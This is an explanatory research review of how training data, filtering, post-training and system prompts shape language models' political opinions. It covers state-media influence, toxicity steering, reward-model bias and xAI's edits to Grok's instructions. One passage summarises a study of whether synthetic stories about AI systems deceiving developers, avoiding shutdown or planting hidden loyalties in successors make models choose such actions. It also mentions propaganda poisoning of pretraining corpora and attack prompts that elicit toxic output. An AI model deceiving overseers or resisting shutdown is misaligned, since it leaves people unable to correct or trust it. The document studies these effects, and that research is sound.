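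Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* but added public opinion. They used a survey on 32 cases before the United States Supreme Court, with at least 1,500 respondents per case. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court decided against such a ban, and 53.6 percent of respondents agreed, including 77.4 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats. Eight models answered each question 30 times. The researchers then searched five large corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the Court's decision from 1 to 5.

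Only two of the models, both versions of an earlier OLMo, were trained on exactly the corpus the researchers examined. Their answers correlated with that corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with the survey responses. On these cases, the most frequent view in the text differed from the middle of public opinion, and the OLMo models' answers were closer to the text. A correlation of 0.6 still leaves nearly two thirds of the variation between cases unexplained.

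Results for the other models show why such correlations are weak evidence about causes. GPT-4o's training data is not public, but its answers also correlated significantly with three of the public corpora. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with a corpus resembling its training data and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers of T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with those of the general public. Xu and colleagues also averaged the ratings for each case, so a corpus split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents would get the same score of 3 as one full of neutral summaries.

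Other work measures how well models predict political text rather than asking them for opinions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that ten models predict social-democratic parties' texts better than those of far-left, far-right and nationalist parties. The latter may be harder to predict because they are scarce in the training data or because their style is unusual.

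### Adding partisan and state-controlled text

Researchers can test cause and effect with the least computing by continuing a finished model's pretraining on chosen text and seeing what changes. Shangbin Feng, Chan Young Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), using two models that were small for the time. They trained copies on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then gave them a political questionnaire. The copies' answers generally moved towards the political leaning of their training text, though most shifts were small.

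So the text can cause a shift, but a model that has already learned from a large corpus doesn't easily lose what it learned. Kocur mentions a similar finding that models did worse on text from after their training period, and that continued pretraining only partly reversed the decline.

In a larger experiment on government propaganda, *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 more from an app that promotes the ideas of Xi Jinping. They looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open dataset of web text, and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of its Chinese portion. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

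The share is much larger among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, where between 3 and 24 percent match state-coordinated text, depending on the name. This text would hardly affect a model's answers about the weather, but answers about the Communist Party's Central Committee would draw on material that the state had partly written.

To test the effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained one copy on the scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, and a third on other Chinese web text. They then gave the copies standard post-training in English, asked them 144 questions about China, and compared each answer with the original model's.

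Training copies of a model on scripted articles, unscripted state media or general web documents made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if training had no effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, as did the copy trained on 64,000 general web documents. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted state media also answered that China is not an autocracy, but described its political system as a hybrid.

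The matched articles rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any Chinese political news would have had the same effect. Waight and colleagues suspect that scripted text is easy for a model to learn because it repeats the same phrases. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of consistently phrased text in a language that has little other text online and is used mostly in one country.

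The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in an ordinary corpus, because they came in one batch late in training, with no other text mixed in. Dilution matters at least in post-training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that mixing in an equal number of neutral examples roughly halved how much left-wing answers on economics spread to other topics. Waight and colleagues repeated their experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

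They therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts about China, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, against about 50 percent for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models' answers in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government, relative to their answers in English, where press freedom was lower. These comparisons are also correlational. People writing in a country's main language may be fonder of that country, though that alone wouldn't explain the link with press freedom.

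The Chinese case shows the risk of using frequency as the standard for mainstream weighting. A government that controls the newspapers can make its own view the most common one in the text, whatever the population or independent experts think. Giving widely copied documents extra weight, as the rule behind *K2-V2* does, could increase the effect. Blocking official websites would do little, because only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. People who don't control newspapers can cause the same problem by posting propaganda on the open web, which can end up in pretraining data, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

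### Changing the text from the start

Continued pretraining can't show what would have happened if the model had learned from a different mix from the start. For that, researchers have to train several models from scratch and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for a different subject, writing about AI, to test whether stories and articles about deceptive or power-hungry AI systems make a model behave that way.

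Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most documents about AI, whether they portrayed it favorably or unfavorably. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The systems choose the misaligned action in the third model's documents, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, and the aligned action in the fourth's.

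The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to test whether the effects would generalise. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before post-training.

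| Training text | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

These differences are causal evidence that a small change in a corpus can have a large effect on behaviour. They also show that the effect needn't be proportional to the amount of text. The same quantity lowered the misaligned share by 36 points in one case and raised it by only 6 in the other, with no rise on questions the documents didn't cover. Part of the reason may be that random choices would give 50 percent. A model that picks the misaligned option 51 percent of the time may not have learned to prefer it, whereas 9 percent is far from chance.

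Adding even one percent to a corpus can also greatly change the mix of viewpoints on a single topic. The blocklist had removed about 46.5 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, and the synthetic documents added 5 billion, equal to about 11 percent of what was removed. Much of the removed text only mentioned AI in passing. In the Dolma 3 sample, 3.84 documents in 100 lean left and 2.17 lean right. Adding one right-leaning document for every 100 in the corpus would cut the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to 1.21.

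The differences remained after identical post-training. When the system instructions asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model trained with aligned examples. But the model trained with misaligned examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when a model has seen clear examples of it. That would support the compromise of keeping extremist writing in the corpus and training the model to rebut it, but one result from another subject is not enough to rely on.

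The timing of the text also matters. Adding the aligned examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers can adjust a mixture without starting again. This also suggests that Waight and colleagues' articles had a strong effect partly because they came last.

These results may not carry over to political opinions. In the test, the model was told that it was an AI assistant, which is the character the synthetic documents described. An essay about rent control doesn't describe that character, so a model could learn from it what supporters of rent control believe without becoming more likely to support rent control itself.

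In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) changed the proportions of competing claims more directly. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. In some corpora, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule. In others, the errors were random.

When the false rule was as common as the correct one, the models showed no preference for the truth. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the models rated the false answer as more probable in 72 percent of comparisons, and when 80 percent did, the figure rose to 90 percent. These figures don't measure how often a model would give the false answer, because a model that had learned the shares perfectly would favour the more common answer in every comparison. The models also showed no preference for the truth outside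 mathematics, after training on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which had consistent substitutions such as "Japan" for every "France".

Random errors had less effect. When half of the solutions in the training data were correct, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent of the probability to the correct answer. When only 20 percent were correct, it still assigned 36 percent. This fits the argument that many judgements together are more accurate than one if their errors are unrelated. It also fits the warning about shared errors, since nothing in the training counteracted a mistake that all the writers made in the same way.

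Krestnikov's results on consistent rules and the findings on China's scripted newspapers both suggest that a uniform message has more influence than scattered ones. Mainstream weighting could therefore benefit a popular misconception or a uniformly repeated party line more than a loose collection of similar opinions. But the evidence from mathematics is limited. One variant of a single false rule lost some probability to the truth, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. The largest models he tested had about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

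A direct test of political mixtures would combine these designs by training otherwise identical models with centrist text making up, say, 20, 40 or 60 percent of the political documents, then measuring their stances, accuracy and ability to argue for each side. Waight and colleagues call training many large models on different mixes prohibitively expensive. But Tice and colleagues completed four runs at the model size they used, each taking about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, the Nvidia processors common in AI data centres. Until someone runs the political test, the evidence that the mix affects opinions comes from continued pretraining, experiments on other subjects and correlations.

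### Whose text survives the filters

Developers change the mix of viewpoints mostly through filters meant for other purposes. The best-known early evidence concerns C4, a large web dataset that Google filtered partly with a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Jesse Dodge and colleagues, 2021) found that the list removed text in African American and Hispanic-aligned English at much higher rates than text in white-aligned English. It also removed many documents that mentioned gay and lesbian people, some of them inoffensive. Later research on high-school newspapers and on websites whose owners describe themselves found that quality classifiers produce comparable differences.

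Developers of newer corpora still use some of these tools. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, an open dataset of about 15 trillion tokens, was filtered in much the same steps as OLMo 3's web text. FineWeb's developers kept documents that a language classifier was at least 65 percent sure were English, and they adopted nearly all of C4's other quality rules. A threshold for English is harmless to most writers, but it can exclude the work of people who mix languages or write in a dialect that was rare in the classifier's training data.

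The bigger change is the use of a language model to judge which text is good. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, developers had Llama 3 70B score sample pages for educational value, then trained a smaller classifier to imitate its scoring. The looser of two thresholds keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about 36 percent of FineWeb, and the stricter one keeps 1.3 trillion, under 9 percent.

When a filter keeps so little text, even modest differences in how much it keeps from each group can have large effects. Suppose the strict filter keeps 10 percent of the documents supporting A or B in the running example, but only 2 percent of those supporting C, because C's supporters mostly write in forums. About 10 percent of the whole corpus remains, and C's share falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. A's share rises slightly to 73 percent, and B's to 26 percent.

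*SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, shows a partial remedy. Its developers compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a dataset with more varied and conversational writing. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and university knowledge, and those trained on DCLM did better on some tests of common sense. The developers settled on 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM, which kept most of both advantages. They chose the ratio for its test scores, so any benefit to the forum writers is only a guess, but the comparison shows that filtering for the most textbook-like text has drawbacks even by the developers' own standards.

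Replacing word lists with language models hasn't removed bias from quality filtering, because the models have biases too. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label individual lines of web text and found that it sometimes marked mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic. Such errors could considerably affect transcripts of speech, though they matter little for encyclopaedia articles. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's classifier and others that rely on language models, and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

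But filtering seems to have much less effect on the balance between left and right. Ceron and colleagues examined four pretraining corpora that had been curated to very different degrees. On each of eight issues, all four leaned the same way, though on some issues the strength of the stance differed. On free-market economic policy, for example, it was roughly twice as strong in some corpora as in others.

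These findings are compatible because a group can lose most of its text without changing the national political balance. If a dialect's speakers wrote one political document in 100, and 60 percent of those documents leaned left, removing all of them would barely change the ratio. A developer who checked only the left-to-right ratio would conclude that the filter was harmless, even though a model trained on the remaining text would learn almost nothing about how those people write or what they care about. A filter could also treat every dialect equally and still discard most of the text from one party's supporters.

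Model-written text can also change the mix without any filter, because as people post more of it online, more of it ends up in later corpora. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) simulated this by training models on social media posts, having them write new posts, and training the next generation partly on those. Over the generations, the share of politically neutral posts grew, and the remaining political content drifted somewhat to the left. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and each generation started from a fresh pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a real corpus would change. It does suggest that a corpus can lose strong opinions without anyone deciding to remove them.

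## Whether the balance can be set after pretraining

A developer who worries about such losses can keep the corpus broad, including extreme text, and adjust the balance of viewpoints later through post-training or instructions given to the model before each conversation. Pretraining would then determine which opinions the model understands, and the later stages would determine which of them it expresses.

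The main argument for this approach is that a model must know a view to describe, recognise or rebut it. A moderator who asks whether a post contains a coded antisemitic phrase needs a model that has learned the phrase. A teacher preparing a lesson on Holocaust denial needs one that can explain which documents the deniers misread. As Mill argued, opponents' summaries of a view are a poor substitute for the original texts.

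Some mistakes are also easier to correct when the balance is set after pretraining. If the corpus contains too much propaganda, the developer can still try to train the model not to repeat it, but a few thousand example answers can't replace a dialect's text after a filter has removed most of it. One model trained on a broad corpus can also serve both a novelist who needs a convincing fascist character and a school that doesn't want such content.

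All this assumes that unwanted text in the corpus doesn't make a model harder to control, and that later training can move a model's opinions to where the developer wants them.

### Training on toxic forum text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic text makes a model harder or easier to control. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4, a filtered web dataset, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. The 4chan share of the training text ranged from 0 to 25 percent across versions, in steps of 5 percentage points. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, a shortage of it can't explain the results.

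Li and colleagues expected the forum posts to help because of how networks store concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so the directions have to overlap. They first studied this in a toy network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, where even the best possible arrangement leaves an average overlap of √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped with others more than common ones did, and the difference shrank as the rare patterns became more frequent. If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, its direction may overlap with that of something harmless, such as blunt criticism, and pushing a model away from toxicity would then also make it less likely to criticize bluntly.

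In the main test, the researchers steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity as the models generated text. They also tried ordinary post-training, including preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. An automated rater scored the output from 0 to 100 for toxicity. The last column of the table shows the models' average error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages their general ability.

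| Share of forum text | Later treatment | Toxicity, prompts about minorities and other groups | Toxicity, prompts chosen to provoke it | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
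| 0% | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Adding forum text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. With steering, toxicity was lowest when forum text made up 10 percent of the data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean text. Preference training worked about equally well at 10 and 15 percent and somewhat worse at 20. Models trained on example answers barely benefited from the forum text, and their toxicity on the prompts about groups fell from 39.3 to 37.5 at best.

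The steering result is weaker on the prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. With medium-strength steering, the model trained with 10 percent forum text scored 14.3 on them, with a prediction error of 2.85. The clean model scored 13.3 at full strength, with an error of 2.88, so the two did about equally well at similar prediction error. On the prompts about groups, the model with forum text was clearly better.

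An older objection to fixing a model later is that unwanted behaviour may only be hidden. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but the right prompt could still draw it out. Li and colleagues similarly searched for prompts that would make their models give harmful answers. Without steering, these attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time whether or not the corpus contained forum text. With strong steering, they succeeded 46 percent of the time against the model trained without forum text and 38.5 percent against the one trained with it. So the forum text didn't make the steered model easier to attack, but neither model was safe. Training on toxic text and correcting the model later is also riskier when anyone can download the model, since a user who undoes the correction gets a more toxic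 model.

Better recognition is the part of this result most likely to carry over to political opinion. Models trained on more forum text became better at identifying toxic statements, and the toy experiment suggests that this depends on how often a pattern appears, whatever the pattern is. A model that has read many defences of monarchy should likewise be better at telling a monarchist from an ordinary conservative. In the running example, this is a reason not to let view C shrink from 5 percent to 1 percent.

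Controlling opinions differs from controlling toxicity. Nearly everyone agrees on which direction to push toxicity, but with opinions the developer has to choose a target, and pushing a model away from one view pushes it towards another. Toxicity also shows in a text's wording, whereas a polite essay for rent control and a polite essay against it may share most of their vocabulary. The forum posts came from a board called "politically incorrect", so the models must have been trained on plenty of extreme political opinion, but Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' political stances changed. They leave to future work whether the result extends beyond toxicity. Tice and colleagues similarly found that examples of misaligned AI did no harm after post-training, but that finding isn't about politics either.

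### What human feedback did to opinions

There is more direct evidence that later training changes a model's opinions, though in the best-known case the developers don't seem to have intended the change. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since replaced, on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions they took from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, then compared these probabilities with the answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups.

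If a question has *N* answers in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all" for instance, the score is

1 − *W*/(*N* − 1).

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. If everyone answers "a great deal" to a question with four options, a model that always gives the next option scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Total variation distance would treat the two models as equally wrong. But high scores can be misleading. If views A, B and C lie in that order on a scale, and residents split 70, 25 and 5 percent, a model that gives A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent scores 0.83.

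The models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate or conservative views. OpenAI's models that had also learned from human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and were further from the public as a whole. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single answer, so its answers showed little of the disagreement found among Democrats. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was above 99 percent.

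The people who gave the feedback are a plausible cause. OpenAI had reported that its raters were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none 65 or older. Older people were among the groups that all the models matched poorly, along with widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. But the models straight from pretraining matched these groups poorly too, so the raters can't be the only reason. Feedback also doesn't always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the models without such training. Comparing released models also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other differences in how the companies trained them.

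Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's. The match improved by about the same amount for most groups, so the groups the model had matched worst remained the worst matched.

Developers usually have human raters judge some answers, then use those judgements to train a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people would like an answer. The assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put 493 of the OpinionQA questions to seven open reward models and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages. These were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. They were also relatively close to the answers of people with incomes below $30,000, and relatively far from those of people with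 more extreme political views and members of some religious groups.

This looks more like Santurkar and colleagues' result for models straight from pretraining than their result for OpenAI's assistants. The difference may be entirely because Elle's reward models came from other developers. The method could also matter. If a reward model scores all the answers to a question almost equally, the percentages come out nearly even and resemble those of any group whose members are divided. An assistant trained to maximize those scores may still give one answer most of the time, because preference training can turn a slight advantage in score into a large majority of responses.

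The seven reward models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, so developers may favour much the same people whichever one they pick. Adding a description of a group to the prompt had very little effect and often made the match with that group worse. A developer who wants widowed people's preferences to count for more probably has to collect ratings from widowed people, because telling the reward model to judge as a widow would do little. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may follow such instructions better.

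### Training for accuracy and for even treatment

Human feedback mixes many aims, but a political lean can also appear when reward models are trained only for accuracy. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, based on small Pythia models, on pairs of true and false statements about science, everyday facts and similar matters, after removing the few that were openly political. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the difference usually grew with model size.

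The preference for left-leaning statements may exist because they were more often accurate. That could account for some of the strong preference on climate change, but hardly for the equally strong preference on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values. On taxes and the death penalty, the preference was weak or went the other way. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones share turns of phrase. A very basic model that uses only short word sequences reproduced the pattern for only one of the four datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more factual, which could also have contributed to the preference.

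The association could also come from pretraining. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, the most left-leaning of the pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined. If factual prose in the Pile often came from the same sites as left-leaning opinion, a model that learned to reward factual-sounding prose might also reward left-leaning opinion. Fulay and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, developers can't set the balance after pretraining without dealing with the associations the model learned from the corpus.

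Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, try to correct political asymmetries directly. They look at how a model treats matching requests rather than which side it agrees with. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws and movements. Either answer could be defended by itself, so the bias shows only when the two are compared.

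The test prompts a model to praise and criticize each topic in 50 pairs, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing are alike for both topics in a pair. Helpfulness consistency measures how fully the model does what the user asked. A model needs to do well on both scores, because it could do well on the first by hedging every answer, or on the second by writing propaganda for whichever side asks.

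The training method rewards both balance and helpfulness. For about 500 prompts, another model writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale between them, and answers at the midpoint score highest. The judge also scores helpfulness, and the training multiplies the two scores, so a refusal gets no reward however balanced it sounds. On about 500 other prompts, the training rewards only helpfulness. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and for some larger commercial models. The last column gives results from a separate test, built on Anthropic's public data, that checks whether a model treats requests from opposing sides comparably.

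| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | not reported |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

These are large changes for about 1,000 prompts, and they didn't require altering the corpus. Phan and colleagues used one company's model as the judge during training and another's for the tests, which makes it less likely that Qwen only learned to satisfy one particular judge. The name "helpfulness consistency" is somewhat misleading because the measure is an average over single answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other only a little could still get a middling score. The even-handedness test compares the sides directly,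 and the trained model's score on it was close to perfect. Instructions alone did less. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount.

The method depends on the two answers that define the midpoint. If the model that writes them makes its right-leaning answers more extreme than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint moves to the right, and the trained model learns to treat the skewed midpoint as balanced. The midpoint can also be factually wrong. In the car-free example, the answer halfway between "sales will fall" and "sales will double" is a sizeable rise, but the best studies found no change. Phan and colleagues say that their training doesn't change consensus positions, and they acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue needn't be the consensus. They suggest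 that developers could aim instead for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate before making recommendations. Their pairs come from American and other Western politics, and each test is a single exchange, so the tests would miss a bias that appears only over a long conversation.

### What Meta and Elon Musk tried to change

Phan and colleagues wanted even treatment and built a reward for it. AI companies also have owners with political opinions, and US Vice President JD Vance has claimed that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. In *The Right's “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Elon Musk is the only owner who has been caught doing this. Meta and Musk's xAI have both said publicly that they wanted to move their models away from a left-leaning default, which both blamed on the training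 data.

When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that the leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics because of "the types of training data available on the internet". Meta gave no evidence for this explanation. It reported that Llama 4 refused under 2 percent of questions on debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 did, at a rate comparable to Grok's. It didn't describe the questions or the scoring, or say which change in training produced the improvement.

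Outsiders can't easily check the claim about Llama's own data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes the sources only in general terms, as publicly available text, licensed text and material from Meta's own services. Ceron and colleagues' work on open corpora supports part of Meta's explanation, but they found the largest imbalance in post-training data. Santurkar and colleagues found that the OpenAI models they tested moved towards liberal respondents' views only after pretraining. Web text is therefore probably one cause among several. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports experts' view that Meta's effort seemed to have less to do with neutrality than with pleasing opponents of "woke" AI.

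In a June 2025 post reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Elon Musk said that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* adds that he asked users of X to contribute "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true. If he had carried out this plan in full, it would have been the most drastic change to a data mixture that any developer has announced. The published tests of Grok are based on its answers, so they can't show how much of its corpus xAI rewrote.

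The changes that outsiders could trace in the following weeks were much simpler, because xAI made them by editing the system prompt, the instructions that Grok receives before every conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that some media information is biased, and that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The New York Times tested successive versions of the instructions on 41 political questions from a survey organisation. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to the newspaper's account in FlowingData (2025). They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

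The instructions changed Grok's answers quickly but imprecisely. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* traces the "MechaHitler" episode to an instruction to be "politically incorrect". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew that instruction. xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the same 41 questions were much more neutral, like those of ChatGPT or Gemini. At that point, Musk had changed how Grok answered on X more than he had changed the underlying model.

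Later versions of Grok do differ from other companies' models, but not consistently across tests. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, from −100 for the most conservative to 100 for the most liberal. Seven leaned clearly left. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its true average could easily be zero. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority and others find it the only right-leaning model they tested. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Swedish researchers found Grok stood apart mainly on migration, crime and gender. In Phan and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average of the commercial models and Grok 4.3 the worst. So one company's models can differ widely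 in how they treat the two sides, even if its owner's opinions haven't changed.

The most lopsided results come from a test in which the models could search the web. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92 percent) and GPT chose the Democrat 1,082 times out of 1,111 (97 percent). Both models refused more than a fifth of the time.

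Search may have contributed to the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, for 23 percent. When the researchers turned search off and named the candidates in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Too few answers remained to show whether Grok would still have favoured Republicans, and the change in the question also complicates the comparison. The test used the companies' APIs, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. Still, even if a developer balances both the corpus and the post-training, the product can be partisan if its search tool keeps returning one side's material.

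Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, is the closest thing to Musk's rewritten corpus that the public can read. Koch and Posztos (2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, using a classifier that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, while the biographies of Democrats showed no difference on average.

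This no longer looks like favouritism once the politicians' voting records are taken into account. On both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the more conservative a politician's record in Congress, the more conservative the biography's author seems, but the increase is about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians are further to the left, and those of the most conservative are further to the right. Koch and Posztos also found no significant extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing a position, so some of the difference may arise only because Grokipedia includes more about what politicians believe. By March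 2026, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. If developers also add it to their training data, later models will learn from a more polarised account of American politicians than Wikipedia gives.

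## How far the comparison with political centrism holds

A model without a partisan slant may still have a kind of politics. If it repeats common opinion, it resembles a party that avoids unusual positions to win voters in the middle. People who accept this comparison tend to judge the model as they would centrism, either praising it as safe and reasonable or criticizing it as timid and too favorable to existing arrangements. Economists have an exact account of why parties move to the middle, so we can check which parts of it apply to a language model.

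### The median voter theorem

The economist Duncan Black proved the median voter theorem in the 1940s, and Anthony Downs applied it to party competition in 1957. If every voter has a favourite position on a single scale and everybody votes for the party nearer to theirs, two parties that want only to win will both end up at the median voter's favourite position. When one party stands there and its rival stands to one side, the median voter and everyone on the other side prefer the first party, and together they make up at least half of the electorate.

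Suppose 100 voters are choosing an income tax rate. Thirty want 20 percent, 25 want 30 percent and 45 want 50 percent. When the voters are ordered by the rate they want, the 50th and 51st both want 30 percent, so 30 percent is the median. A party that proposes 30 percent beats a party proposing 50 percent by 55 votes to 45, and a party proposing 20 percent by 70 to 30.

A model pretrained on one document from each of these people would propose 50 percent in 45 answers out of 100 and the median rate in only 25, less often than either alternative. An assistant that always gave the most common answer would propose 50 percent, which would lose a two-way vote against either of the other rates. Matching the training text can therefore lead to the opposite result from appealing to the median voter.

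The comparison with political centrism is limited because pretraining works differently from an election. A party gains a great deal when its support rises from 49 to 51 percent, but a model's prediction penalty has no special threshold at 50 percent. A corpus also has no fixed electorate. One person can write thousands of documents while most people write none, and text by foreigners or people who have died counts the same as any other.

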